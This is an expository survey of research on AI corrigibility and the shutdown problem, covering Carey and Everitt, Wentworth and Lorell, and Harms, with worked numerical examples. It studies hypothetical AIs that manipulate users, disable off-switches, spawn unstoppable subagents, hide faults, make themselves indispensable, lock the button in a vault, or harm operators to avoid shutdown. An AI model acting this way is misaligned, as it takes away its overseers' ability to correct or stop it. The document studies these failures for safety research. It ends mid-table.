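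The diagram separates the AI's decision to stop from the shutdown itself. It can therefore represent an AI that tries to obey but fails because subagents it built earlier keep running, or one that resists until someone cuts its power.

Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Half of its users gain 1 if the conversation continues and the other half lose 1, while ending it is worth 0 to everyone. Without manipulation, users ask to stop exactly when the conversation is bad for them. But the chatbot can manipulate them, which reverses their requests, and it can ignore a request by opening a new chat window. Users gain 0.5 on average if the chatbot obeys them without manipulating them, but lose 0.5 on average if it manipulates them and then obeys, because only those harmed by the conversation continue it.

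### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. The first is obedience:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The chatbot that opens a new window fails this test. An AI that has disconnected its off-switch also fails, even if its users are so satisfied that they would never use it, because do(H = 0) includes requests that would never occur naturally. The AI with the disconnected switch would pass a weaker version, obedience "on distribution," which covers only requests that people really make.

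The second condition is that the AI ensures vigilance. A person is vigilant if

E[U | what they observe] < E[U with S = 0 | what they observe] implies H = 0

A human is vigilant if, with probability 1, they request a shutdown whenever it would be better for them than the AI's actual policy, given what they can observe. The manipulative chatbot fails this condition because the users it harms ask it to continue. Someone who always requests a shutdown is vigilant, but a person who knows more about the AI's plans can be vigilant with fewer requests.

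An AI could meet both conditions and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over an electricity network and arranges for the network to fail without it. Leaving it on costs people 5, but shutting it down costs them 50, so a vigilant person need not ask. The third condition, caution, excludes this:

E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a looser definition than shutdown instructability, which it describes as stronger and more nuanced. Under the looser definition, an agent may resist shutdown for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later.

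Carey and Everitt's first theorem is that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. Suppose the person might observe any of three things:

| What the person observes | Probability | Value if the AI continues | Value of a shutdown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good signs | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | Continues |
| Warning signs | 0.3 | −10 | 1 | Shuts down |
| Mixed signs | 0.2 | 2 | −3 | Continues |

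When shutting down is better, a vigilant person requests it and an obedient AI complies, so the person gets the value of a shutdown. Otherwise they get at least that much. On average, the AI's policy is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which is worth at least 0 if the AI is cautious. In this example, the AI's policy averages 4.7 and always shutting down averages 0.2.

### What the conditions leave out

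Obedience covers most of the 2015 conditions, because a request can produce S = 0 every time only if the off-switch works and the subagents stop too. It only partly covers manipulation. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and as long as the combined result was good for them, a vigilant person would have no need to stop it. The AI could even manipulate people into being vigilant.

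Carey and Everitt say that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by threatening people, deceiving them or withholding information. This seems too strong, because their definition of vigilance depends on what people can observe. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of developing a fault, and letting it continue is worth −20 to people if it has the fault and 5 if it doesn't. If the AI hides the fault, people know only that continuing is worth 2.5 on average, so they count as vigilant even if they never request a shutdown. If it reported the fault, they would shut it down whenever the fault occurred and average 4.5. Both policies are shutdown instructable, and the theorem guarantees only that the average won't fall below 0.

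The definition also leaves out the AI's intentions, whereas the 2015 paper required that an AI not *attempt* to manipulate anyone. Carey and Everitt consider this an advantage because an evaluator can test behavior without access to the AI's internals. But whether an AI meets the definition also depends on the person using it, so the same chatbot might be shutdown instructable with an attentive user but not with a distracted one.

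### Shutdown alignment

Vigilance takes constant supervision, which may be impractical. The alternative is an AI that works out for itself when to stop. A policy is shutdown aligned if

E[U | what the person observes] < E[U with S = 0 | what the person observes] implies S = 0 with probability 1

The only change is that S replaces H on the right, so the AI must shut down when it should, whatever the person asks for. Every shutdown instructable policy is also shutdown aligned. Nearly the same proof as before shows that any policy that is cautious and shutdown aligned is beneficial.

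But a shutdown aligned AI can take control away from people. Suppose the chatbot manipulates its users, which reverses their requests, and then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, so every conversation ends exactly when it should. Now suppose that users come to care only about being obeyed, gaining 1 when the chatbot does as they ask and losing 1 when it doesn't:

| Policy | Average with the original values | Average if users only want to be obeyed |
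|---|---|---|
| Leave users alone and obey | 0.5 | 1 |
| Manipulate users and do the opposite | 0.5 | −1 |
| Always shut down | 0 | 0 |

The manipulative chatbot did well only because it had worked out what users wanted from the conversation. Shutdown instructability therefore better preserves human control.

Another theorem gives conditions under which a shutdown aligned AI has to let people decide. The AI must be cautious, must keep running in some cases, and must have reliable control over its own shutdown. It must also be uncertain enough about what people value that, whenever someone requests a shutdown or fails to be vigilant, it can't rule out that shutting down would be better. If such an AI ignored requests or allowed lapses in vigilance, it would sometimes continue when it should have stopped, which shutdown alignment forbids. The theorem doesn't apply to the manipulative chatbot,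 because the chatbot can work out a user's values exactly by reversing the request. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only the weaker kind of obedience, in which the AI has to obey only the requests that a vigilant person would make.

### The link with non-obstruction

Turner's non-obstruction requires that switching on an AI leave people no worse off, whichever of a set of goals they have. Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction. *Human Control* partly confirms this by showing that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in people's values and behavior that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if everyone who was vigilant before it remains vigilant. This excludes, for example, a change in which people turn against a chatbot but stop paying attention to it.

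One direction of the proof follows from the benefit theorem. Changing people's values doesn't affect whether the AI would shut down under do(H = 0), so an obedient AI stays obedient. By assumption, people also stay vigilant, so they do at least as well as they would with a shutdown.

For the other direction, Carey and Everitt construct a person who would suffer greatly from any failure. Suppose that, compared with a shutdown, an AI leaves this person 1,000 worse off in the 1% of cases where it disobeys and 5 better off in the rest. The average is 4.95 − 10 = −5.05, so a shutdown would be better for them. A large enough loss makes a shutdown better however rare the disobedience is. A similar construction works for lapses in vigilance, so both conditions require a probability of exactly 1.

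The theorem seems to contradict Turner's example of an AI that hides from people and can't be corrected but doesn't reduce what they can achieve, but the two consider different sets of goals. Carey and Everitt include the goals of people who mind disobedience for its own sake, which the hidden AI would obstruct. Turner's example works only if those goals are excluded.

Carey and Everitt also use a different baseline. Turner's was what people could do if the AI stayed off, whereas theirs is a shutdown after the AI's first action. The AI that took over the electricity network can therefore pass their version of non-obstruction, because the takeover made the baseline worse, and only the caution condition excludes it.

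### Two forms of indifference

Carey and Everitt use their definitions to examine three earlier algorithms. The first is utility indifference, where a correction term makes up for what the AI loses when someone requests a shutdown. They prove that it yields a weakly shutdown instructable policy, given a large enough penalty for ignoring requests and four assumptions:

1. Whatever the AI does first to pursue its normal task, as if no request will come, leaves people vigilant.
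2. After that first action, the AI is still able to obey.
3. People might make either request, whatever the AI does.
4. Shutting down is harmless under every policy.

The algorithm does not ensure that these assumptions hold. The second assumption fails if the AI builds subagents that can't be stopped, and an AI that plans as if no request will come has no reason to avoid building them.

The second algorithm, causal indifference, deals with that problem by making the AI prepare for both requests. It maximizes

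E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

where R_N is the reward for the normal task and R_S penalizes the AI for staying on. An unstoppable subagent would keep running under do(H = 0) and incur the penalty, so the AI has a reason not to build one. With a large enough penalty, this algorithm yields a fully shutdown instructable policy, as long as an obedient policy exists and the AI's best policies are cautious and ensure vigilance. That last assumption is again one that the algorithm does nothing to secure.

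One counterexample defeats both methods. Suppose a chatbot earns a bonus for flattering its users, and flattery also makes half of those who should leave ask to stay. Half of all users benefit from the conversation, gaining 1.5 each, while a user who stays when they should leave loses 4. Without flattery, the average is 0.75. With flattery, a quarter of all users stay when they shouldn't, and the average falls to 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, which is worse than shutting down. Both kinds of indifferent AI flatter their users, then obey every request. They flatter to earn the bonus, and the users' loss of vigilance is a side effect to which they are indifferent, since a changed request gains them nothing.

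Jessica Taylor (2016), in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, had already found other faults in the causal version. Taylor imagined a die with two very rare results, one that makes a hidden mechanism jam the button and one that makes the mechanism press it. The AI cares only about what happens after these two results, so it has no reason to influence people's attempts to press the button. But it then acts as if people's intentions had no effect on whether the button is pressed, so anyone can offer it losing bets, as Soares later noticed with tailcalled's design.

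Taylor credits the second problem to Eliezer Yudkowsky. If people press the button and it jams, they may use bombs instead. The AI cares about the cases where the button jams, so it has a reason to prevent this, perhaps by manipulating people psychologically. Taylor thought telling people not to use bombs would be a brittle and unrealistic solution. Holtman's factory agent had a similar problem when it planned around an attack that would never happen.

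### Learning what people want

The third algorithm is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, the framework behind Carey's game with the sign error. The AI tries to maximize a person's utility, which it doesn't know and has to infer from what the person does. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the person, and only the person knows which. Switching off is worth 0 and acting is worth 1 on average, but waiting is worth 5 on average, because the person will allow the action only when it is worth 10.

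This incentive depends on what each side knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a person and an AI who each see only part of the situation, and proves that the AI may then have a reason to disable its off-switch even if the person is perfectly rational. The AI always defers to a person who is better informed than it is and never to one who is less informed.

Carey and Everitt show that CIRL aims at shutdown alignment, not shutdown instructability. It achieves alignment if the AI can work out the person's values exactly, knows everything else the person observes, and controls its own shutdown, and if the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. In their counterexample, a person wants one of three things with equal probability: task 1, task 2 or a shutdown. Doing the right task is worth 1, doing the wrong one is worth −1, and shutting down is worth 0. Manipulating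 the person brings a small bonus but shifts their answer to the next option on the list. An AI that knows this can manipulate them, shift the answer back and collect the bonus. But some people's answers may shift the other way:

| Policy | Answers shift as expected | Answers shift the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, and obey | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Manipulate, then decode the answer | Slightly above 0.67 | About −0.67 |

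A CIRL agent chooses the second policy if it is confident enough about how people will react. If it is wrong, people would have been better off shutting it down, and their instructions can't correct the mistake because the agent is misreading them.

### Enforcing the conditions directly

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximizes any task reward R, but considers only policies that meet all three conditions:

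maximize E[R] subject to P(vigilance) = 1, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1 and E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0

If at least one policy meets the conditions, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable policy. This follows directly because the algorithm's constraints are the definition of shutdown instructability.

To check obedience, the AI needs an accurate causal model of the world and a clear concept of shutdown, both of which are hard to supply. Shutting down a simple machine means unplugging it, but abruptly switching off an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has outsourced its work might achieve nothing. Ideally, the AI would stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to people.

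Vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of U, the person's true utility function, which Carey and Everitt regard as a serious limit. If designers knew U, they could build an AI that maximized it, and instructions would be much less useful. Corrigibility is meant to protect people when designers get the utility function wrong, so an algorithm that takes the correct one as an input is not a satisfactory solution. Nayebi makes a similar objection, and in a later proof of net benefit assumes vigilance and caution so that Carey and Everitt's theorem applies.

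Even if U contained an error, the AI would still stop when asked, unlike the faulty AI in Carey's game, because the obedience constraint doesn't include U. But the AI might leave people unaware of the reasons to ask, or make a shutdown very harmful to them.

Carey and Everitt suggest ways to approximate vigilance and caution without full knowledge of U. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, an AI could learn to explain the consequences of its plans, and interpretability tools could help detect lies. For caution, they suggest penalties such as Attainable Utility Preservation, which favor small or reversible effects. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because ensuring vigilance with probability 1 is a strict demand, and they leave open how close an approximation must be for safety. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) aims only at obedience, so any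 vigilance or caution must come from the goal the designers start with.

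## Two subagents that each assume the button's state (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024)

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm needs the person's true utility function as an input. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, John Wentworth and David Lorell took on a smaller problem: designing an agent that doesn't manipulate its shutdown button, responds to it, and ensures that any agents it creates, and any agents those create, behave the same way. They understood this combination to be what had given Soares and colleagues the most trouble in 2015.

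In Wentworth and Lorell's toy problem, the AI acts twice. After the first action, someone may press the button, and the AI sees whether they did before taking the second. The first action can be large, such as building a team of other agents. The designers supply two utility functions, u1 for the normal task and u2 for shutting down.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues, much as Thornley does, that the behavior people want requires a gap in the agent's preferences, which no standard utility maximizer can have. An agent made of two subagents that must agree can have such a gap, because neither subagent can impose its ranking on the other.

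### How the veto works

The task subagent maximizes

E[u1 | do(unpressed), observations]

and the shutdown subagent maximizes

E[u2 | do(pressed), observations]

Each subagent plans as if the button were in the state that favors it and nothing could change that. If either vetoes an action, the AI takes a default action instead. The two can also negotiate and make binding contracts.

Suppose the default is to do nothing, and the AI is considering three other ways to begin:

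| First action | Task subagent | Shutdown subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 |
| Build a helper that obeys the button | 10 | 6 |
| Build a helper that ignores the button | 11 | −20 |
| Build the obedient helper and talk people out of pressing | 9 | 6 |

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the AI won't build a child agent that ignores the shutdown button. The task subagent prefers this child agent because it takes slightly fewer resources to build, but the shutdown subagent vetoes it because it would keep running after the button is pressed. The AI's first action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents, so it has to keep both the task and shutdown possible. Causal indifference and tailcalled's B_s + V_f instead add their two terms, so a large enough gain in one can outweigh a loss in the other. With a veto, the shutdown subagent would reject the child agent even if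 it were worth 1,000 to the task subagent, unless something else made up for the shutdown subagent's loss.

The task subagent would lose a point by talking people out of pressing the button and would gain nothing, since it already acts as if nobody will press it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect the AI not to manipulate the button, though this was the claim they were least confident about.

The AI responds to the button because its two subagents make a bet. The task subagent treats a press as impossible, so it expects to lose nothing by agreeing to hand over control if someone presses the button. The shutdown subagent treats a press as certain, so it agrees to hand over control if nobody does. Once the button's state is known, one of them has full control.

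Wentworth and Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences tend to make contracts that complete them, which could close the gap again. One commenter worried about a deal in which the AI sleeps when it would have made few paperclips and stays awake when it would make many. The overall chance of sleep would be the same, but the button would no longer determine when the AI slept. Wentworth replied that neither subagent loses anything by betting on the button, so they will make that bet first, and any later deal has to look good to them given that bet. The commenter pointed out that subagents with limited reasoning might think of the bad deal first.

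Another commenter thought Holtman had already solved the problem. Wentworth looked at Holtman's work for about an hour and concluded that it fails on child agents. In his test case, the agent builds either a machine that makes one petrol car per step forever or one that switches to electric cars after the button is pressed. Holtman's correction term sets the agent's total at the press to what it would expect if petrol cars still earned 2 points and electric cars 1. With his discount, the machine that ignores the button is worth 20 and the one that obeys it is worth 10, so the agent builds the machine that ignores the button.

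The commenter replied that Holtman's fuller version, with its 10,000-point penalty, chooses stoppable successors in simulation. Wentworth expected it to fail too, but was less sure. The penalty seems to work here on Holtman's figures, because a machine that keeps making petrol cars after the button is pressed would earn −20, which is low enough to trigger it.

### The paperclip lottery

One objection to the claim about manipulation involves a lottery that someone has entered on the AI's behalf. If the AI wins, it gets many paperclips and becomes harder to shut down. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of winning, the task subagent values a win at 100 and a loss at 10, and people press the button half the time whatever the result. The task subagent's expected value is then 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19.

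The AI could plan to make sure that nobody presses the button after a win. If the task subagent averages only over the futures in which the button stays unpressed, it counts every win but only half of the losses:

(0.10 × 100 + 0.45 × 10) / 0.55 ≈ 26.4

The plan raises the average only by changing which futures are included in it, without making the AI more likely to win. The shutdown subagent also prefers the plan, so neither subagent has a reason to veto it. Suppose the shutdown subagent values a press at 0 after a loss and at −20 after a win, when the AI is harder to stop. Its average over futures where the button is pressed is then −2 without the plan and 0 with it, because the plan removes every win from those futures.

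But the formulas use do(), which sets the button in every future, wins and losses alike:

| How the subagents treat the button | Task subagent, without and with the plan | Shutdown subagent, without and with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on its state | 19 → 26.4 | −2 → 0 |
| Set its state with do() | 19 → 19 | −2 → −2 |

Wins still make up 10% of the futures under do(unpressed), so the task subagent gains nothing. If the plan loses even half a point, its value falls to 18.5. Wentworth gave this reply, and the commenter agreed that the objection had assumed ordinary conditioning. The same reasoning rules out the coin-toss arm from 2015.

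Interventions remove the reward for manipulation but don't penalize it. If an advertising campaign brought in one extra paperclip and also discouraged people from pressing the button, the task subagent would favor it, and the shutdown subagent would have no reason to object, since it acts as if the button will be pressed anyway. This is essentially the same counterexample as the flattering chatbot that Carey and Everitt used against two kinds of indifference.

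The veto doesn't solve the problem of the bombs in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* either, because the task subagent plans for futures in which people push the button and nothing happens. Suppose people try to press it half the time and then do 4 points of damage by other means, so the task subagent loses 2 points on average. If manipulating people into giving up would lose it only 1 point, it would prefer to manipulate them. The shutdown subagent plans for futures in which the button works and people don't need bombs, so it may not object to the plan.

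### A button in a vault

Wentworth and Lorell say that their design doesn't try to keep the button working or its operators alive. If the AI kills the operators as a side effect, neither subagent would necessarily object. Wentworth also confirmed that the shutdown subagent wouldn't veto removing the button, because it acts as if the button will be pressed regardless. The hope is that the task subagent won't bother to remove a button that it expects nobody to press.

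Both subagents want to know the button's state, because their bet depends on it. An earlier single-agent design in *stop buttons and causal graphs* has a similar incentive. In one example, the button won't work until the AI repairs a circuit breaker. An AI that is certain nobody will press the button considers the repair a waste of time. But one that assigns a press a fixed 50% chance will accept a small loss to make the repair, because it wants to find out which case it is in.

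One commenter worried that the two subagents would agree to copy the AI onto other machines without the part that carries the button signal. Wentworth welcomed the copying but expected the signal to survive, because each subagent is sure the button will be in the state that favors it and so expects any false reading to hurt it.

Keeping people away from the button may be the best way to get an accurate reading of it. The commenter who had proposed the lottery pointed out that people could cut the wires or stand between the button and the camera, so both subagents would like to put the button in a high-security vault full of sensors. Suppose that people's presence causes a false reading 2% of the time, which lowers the task subagent's expected value from 10 to 9.8. A vault that used resources worth 0.1 and prevented every error would raise it to 9.9. The shutdown subagent would gain in the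 same way, but nobody could then press the button.

This counterexample is more serious than the lottery because it works even with do(). It comes from setting the button rather than the wish to press it. Under the formula in *Stop button*, a vault that kept everyone out would lower the AI's score.

### Bets that both subagents accept

Jessica Taylor had found that the earlier causal method could lead an AI to accept losing bets, and she raised the same problem with this proposal. Suppose people try to press the button half the time, and someone offers the AI a bet that pays it $2 if the button's state differs from what people try to do and charges it $1 if the two match. The task subagent assumes the button is not pressed, so it expects a difference whenever people try to press it. The shutdown subagent assumes the button is pressed, so it expects a difference whenever they don't try. If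 both value money, each expects to gain 50 cents on average, so neither vetoes the bet. But if the button works, its state always matches what people try to do, and the AI loses $1 every time.

Wentworth didn't think this was necessarily fatal, since he expected corrigible agents to be inefficient in some ways. His first idea for a repair was to add a third subagent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about making money on bets inside the AI. It would profit from the other two's mistakes until the AI's overall odds were sensible. He didn't know whether it would also give the AI a reason to influence the button. It might, because anyone who stands to win $10 if the button is pressed gains by making a press more likely. Wentworth and Lorell had already mentioned that bets with outsiders might bring manipulation back.

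Another commenter argued that Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of problem altogether by designing a utility function that produced the right behavior without false beliefs. Wentworth's subagents don't have to believe literally that the button is cut off from the world, because they can use do() in planning. But they still act on that assumption, so they can be exploited through the bets.

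### What each subagent would do about the other

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both subagents are ideal reasoners who negotiate, and set aside the possibility that one might break out and act alone. One commenter thought each subagent would have a reason to murder the other before anyone could press the button, to get rid of the other's veto. In the table of first actions, the task subagent settles for the obedient helper, worth 10, but without the veto it could have the other helper, worth 11. The commenter added that the balance might fail if one subagent became much smarter than the other.

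Even peaceful subagents have to decide how to divide the gains from cooperating. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to give the task subagent most of the bargaining power so that the AI would mostly do its job. A commenter replied that each subagent could demand an equal share and threaten to veto everything else. In the table's example, this threat is more credible coming from the shutdown subagent, which drops from 6 to 5 if talks fail, while the task subagent drops from 10 to 0. The commenter considered making some vetoes less likely to work, or giving the subagents beliefs that would discourage threats, but thought each idea would cause new problems.

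The designers must also supply u1 and u2 and define "pressed" in a way that both subagents and the button's users agree on. The definition must stay the same as the subagents learn more about the world. Wentworth and Lorell leave these problems unsolved and stress that u2 in particular has to work.

### When doing nothing is the default

The default action determines how much the AI can do. Wentworth and Lorell call this the most important new problem their design creates. The obvious default is to do nothing, which usually isn't too bad. But if u2 simply rewards inactivity, the shutdown subagent can't do better than that default and will veto everything else. In the table, the shutdown subagent allows the obedient helper because it values that at 6 and doing nothing at only 5. If it valued doing nothing at 7, the AI would never start work. But people might also dislike a default that the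 shutdown subagent dislikes enough to bargain over. One commenter thought choosing the default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

The veto may also rule out investment. A commenter compared a default that always earns 0 with an action that loses 1 now and earns 10 in every later step, for a net gain of 89 over ten steps. The shutdown subagent is certain that the AI will shut down at the second step, so it expects to lose 1 and gain nothing. Wentworth answered that u2 need not count that loss, since the two utility functions measure different things. This answers the example as stated, but u2 would have to allow ordinary spending while still penalizing anything that makes shutdown harder.

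### More than one chance to press

With only two subagents, the design covers a single opportunity to press the button. One commenter described a child agent that checks the button once, then pursues u2 forever if someone has pressed it and u1 forever if nobody has. Both subagents would accept this, since each assumes the button state that makes the child pursue its own goal. If nobody had pressed the button by the time of the check, the child would eventually have a reason to destroy it.

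For an AI that runs longer, Wentworth and Lorell propose one subagent for each time T at which the first press might come, and another for the case where it never comes:

E[u2 | do(unpressed before T, pressed at T), observations]

E[u1 | do(never pressed), observations]

An AI whose button could be pressed at any of ten steps would have eleven subagents, one for each step and one for the case where the button is never pressed. The subagent that assumes a press at step five would presumably veto creating a child AI that stopped checking the button after step one.

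Wentworth and Lorell hoped to extend the method from a button to other ways of giving instructions, with a subagent for every possible sequence of instructions. A commenter objected that the number of vetoes would grow exponentially. Ten yes-or-no instructions would need 1,024 subagents, and if each independently had a 1% chance of vetoing an action, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 1 in 30,000. Another commenter replied that subagents for nearby press times would want similar things, so adding more of them need not add many vetoes. The first commenter accepted this for the button but not for requests as different as building a fusion plant and baking a chocolate cake.

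## Expected principal utility over sampled values (Harms, 2024)

Max Harms proposed a formula in 2024 that uses an average instead of the veto that Wentworth and Lorell give each subagent. It compares how well a person does by acting on their own values with how well they would do by acting on values picked at random. The bigger the difference, the more power the person has. An AI scores well if it increases that power without changing what the person values.

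Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but he did this work as his own project. He thinks corrigibility is a single, fairly simple property: the AI reliably helps its principal fix flaws in the AI and in the results of its actions. He compared the 2015 approach, which started with shutdown, to growing an animal's organs separately and hoping to sew them together. He thinks corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, a plan that Potham and Harms (2025) set out in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*.

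Harms began with a points system for the shutdown button:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| The principal exists and can give commands that reflect their preferences | +50 |
| The AI follows the principal's commands, including to shut down | +100 |
| The AI manipulates the principal, which includes disabling or killing them | −200 |

An AI told to make paperclips gets 150 points for doing so honestly. If it killed the principal to avoid a shutdown command, it would get at most −100. But this scoring only works if the AI already knows what manipulation is. Harms therefore looked for a definition, starting from the idea that manipulating people is roughly the opposite of giving them power.

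### Measuring one person's power

The formula has four variables. The environment, x, is everything that comes before a person's values and might shape them, such as their genes or a brainwashing campaign. The person's values, v, assign a number to each outcome. The action, a, is what the person chooses to do, and the domain, d, is the part of the world whose outcome we care about, such as the person's diet. Harms assumes that every set of values has some chance of arising in every environment, and that a person with any values has some chance of taking any action.

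Local power is the power that a person with values v has in environment x:

localPower(x, v) = E[v(d) | acts on v, real values v′] − E[v(d) | acts on v′, real values v′]

Here v′ is another set of values, drawn at random from a fixed distribution Q, and E averages over these draws. In the first term, the person acts as someone with values v would, and in the second, as someone with values v′ would. Both terms measure how good the outcome is according to v.

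In the first term, the person's real values are v′ but they act on v, as if by mistake. Harms chose this setup because values can affect the world without any choice by the person. For example, someone's face might show that they want cake even as they order pizza. If the real values were v in one term and v′ in the other, the formula would also credit the person's action with the effects of other people reading their face. Keeping v′ in both terms ensures that any difference in the outcome comes from the action.

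### Queen Alice's dinner

Harms's example is a queen named Alice, whose servants bring her one of three foods. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favorite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants ignore her facial expression and bring what she ordered only 70% of the time, and each of the other foods 15% of the time.

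| Food | Value to Alice | Chance she orders it | Chance she gets it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 80 | 90% | 64.5% | 51.6 |
| Cake | 10 | 5% | 17.75% | 1.8 |
| Broccoli | −50 | 5% | 17.75% | −8.9 |

The contributions add up to 44.5, which is the first term. For the second term, Alice orders according to random tastes. Q gives each food a random whole number from −100 to 100, so each food is equally likely to be the favorite and equally likely to arrive. The expected value by her own values is then (80 + 10 − 50) / 3, or about 13.3. Her local power is the difference between the two terms, about 31.

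Other servants would give her more power or less:

| Servants | Acting on her own tastes | Acting on random tastes | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70.0 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Read her wishes and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Make her order pizza, then bring it | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0 |

Perfect servants raise her power to about 57. Servants who read her wishes would actually bring her pizza every time, which is better for her than the 70 she can expect from perfect servants. But the formula replaces her tastes with the random tastes v′ in both terms, so these servants bring the favorite food under v′ whatever she orders. Her power is zero because her orders make no difference.

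Harms had earlier tried comparing Alice's action with doing nothing. He rejected this baseline because it would favor an AI that watches her body language and gives her what she wants as soon as she does anything at all. Suppose she gets no dinner, worth 0, if she does nothing. If she coughs or orders broccoli, the AI still brings her the pizza she wants. Her choice of action would be irrelevant, yet the earlier formula would score her power at 80 with this AI and only 70 with servants who always followed her orders.

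One commenter thought a corrigible AI should do what its principal wants, treating commands as especially strong evidence of that. Harms objected that an AI might read someone's deepest desires and become confident that it knew better than they did. It would then ignore an order to shut down, because shutting down would be a bad way to satisfy those desires. Potham and Harms apply the same standard to a more innocent case, in which an AI told to throw away all the food in a pantry gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. They count this as incorrigible because the AI is pursuing something other than the principal's power to direct it.

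Another commenter asked why the AI wouldn't steer people toward requests that were easy to satisfy. The last row of the table shows that this wouldn't help, because if Alice orders pizza regardless of her tastes, both terms are the same and her power is zero. Partial pressure lowers her power too. Suppose an AI with perfect servants makes her order pizza half the time and leaves her alone otherwise. She gets better dinners, worth 75 on average, but she would get 46.7 by acting on random tastes, so her power falls from 56.7 to 28.3. Harms suspected, but didn't prove, that any pressure on people's actions that doesn't come from their values lowers their power.

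The formula also avoids some counterexamples to Turner's measure of corrigibility in bits, which gave the highest score to an AI that consistently did the opposite of what people asked. Suppose Alice's servants bring broccoli when she orders pizza, pizza when she orders cake and cake when she orders broccoli. Until she learns the pattern, she can expect −40.5 from her own orders, and her local power is about −54. tailcalled's torture-chamber AI would also score badly, because Harms's formula uses what people with given values *would* do, not everything they *could* do. Almost nobody would enter the chamber, so almost everyone would act alike and have no power over the AI.

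### Why the values come from a fixed distribution

Local power describes a person with one particular set of values. To get a person's power in an environment, Harms averages over all the values they might have had:

power(x) = E[localPower(x, v)], with v also drawn from Q

For Alice, this comes to about 42.7 with perfect servants and 23.5 with the original ones.

It might seem more natural to use the values that Alice is actually likely to have. Suppose there are only two foods, she values her favorite at 100 and the other at 0, and she always gets what she orders:

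| Chance that Alice prefers pizza | Power, using her actual distribution | Power, using a fixed 50:50 distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50 |
| 90% | 18 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |

In the first row, v and v′ are always the same, so Alice seems powerless even though she gets exactly what she orders. An AI could also raise her power score from 18 to 50 by making her tastes more random. With a fixed distribution, changing her tastes has no direct effect on the score. Turner maximized over the person's possible policies for a similar reason.

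Any distribution over values chosen in advance would remove the reward for randomness. Harms wanted one that gives simpler values more weight, so that "as much pizza as possible" would be more likely than a preference for pizza on odd-numbered days and cake on the rest. Giving every set of values an equal chance works for three foods, but there are usually infinitely many sets, and their chances can't all be equal and add up to 100%. Harms admitted that the choice of simplicity was somewhat arbitrary.

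Harms also put all values on the same bounded scale, so that someone who rated pizza at a million wouldn't dominate the average. He didn't stretch each person's ratings to fill the scale, because a person may care more about other things than about dinner.

The formula has to hold the environment fixed while it varies the values. Suppose an AI tosses a coin. On heads, it makes Alice love pizza and serves her pizza, and on tails it does the same with cake. If the calculation left the result of the toss open, assuming that Alice loved pizza would imply that the coin landed heads and that she was served pizza. She would seem to get pizza because she wanted it. If the toss is fixed at heads, she gets pizza whatever tastes the formula assigns her, so her power is zero.

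### Empowerment and the full score

An AI's empowerment score compares people's power under its policy π with their power under the null policy, π₀:

empowerment(π) = E[power | π] − E[power | π₀]

If an AI trained Alice's original servants until they were perfect, its empowerment would be 42.7 − 23.5 = 19.2. This measure of empowerment differs from the older one that Turner drew on, which *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) traces to Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in 2005. The older measure depends on how many different results a person can produce, whether or not the person would value them.

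Empowerment can't be the only thing scored, because it gives an AI no reason to leave people's values alone. Suppose a drug would make Alice order her favorite food every time but also change which food that was. With perfect servants, her power would rise from 42.7 to about 50.2. The formula samples her values from Q, so it wouldn't penalize the change in her real tastes.

Harms first dealt with this through a separate measure of manipulation, which increases when people lose power and when their values change:

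manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim − 1

Here sim is the similarity between the principal's likely values under the AI's policy and under the null policy, from 1 for identical distributions to 0 for ones with no overlap. If the AI costs people no power and sim is 1, manipulation is zero. But almost anything an AI does might slightly change what someone values. If sim were 0.999, manipulation would be about 0.001, and under the points system the AI would lose 200 points for it. Harms concluded that the thresholds were artificial and that one formula should replace all three rules:

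corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

P(V | π) is the distribution of values that the principal would actually have under policy π, in contrast to Q. One way to calculate the similarity is to raise e to the power of minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If Alice would have had a 90% chance of preferring pizza and a 10% chance of preferring cake without the AI, and the drug makes the two equally likely, the similarity is 0.6. The scores are then:

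| Policy | Empowerment | Similarity | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Train the servants | 19.2 | 1 | 19.2 |
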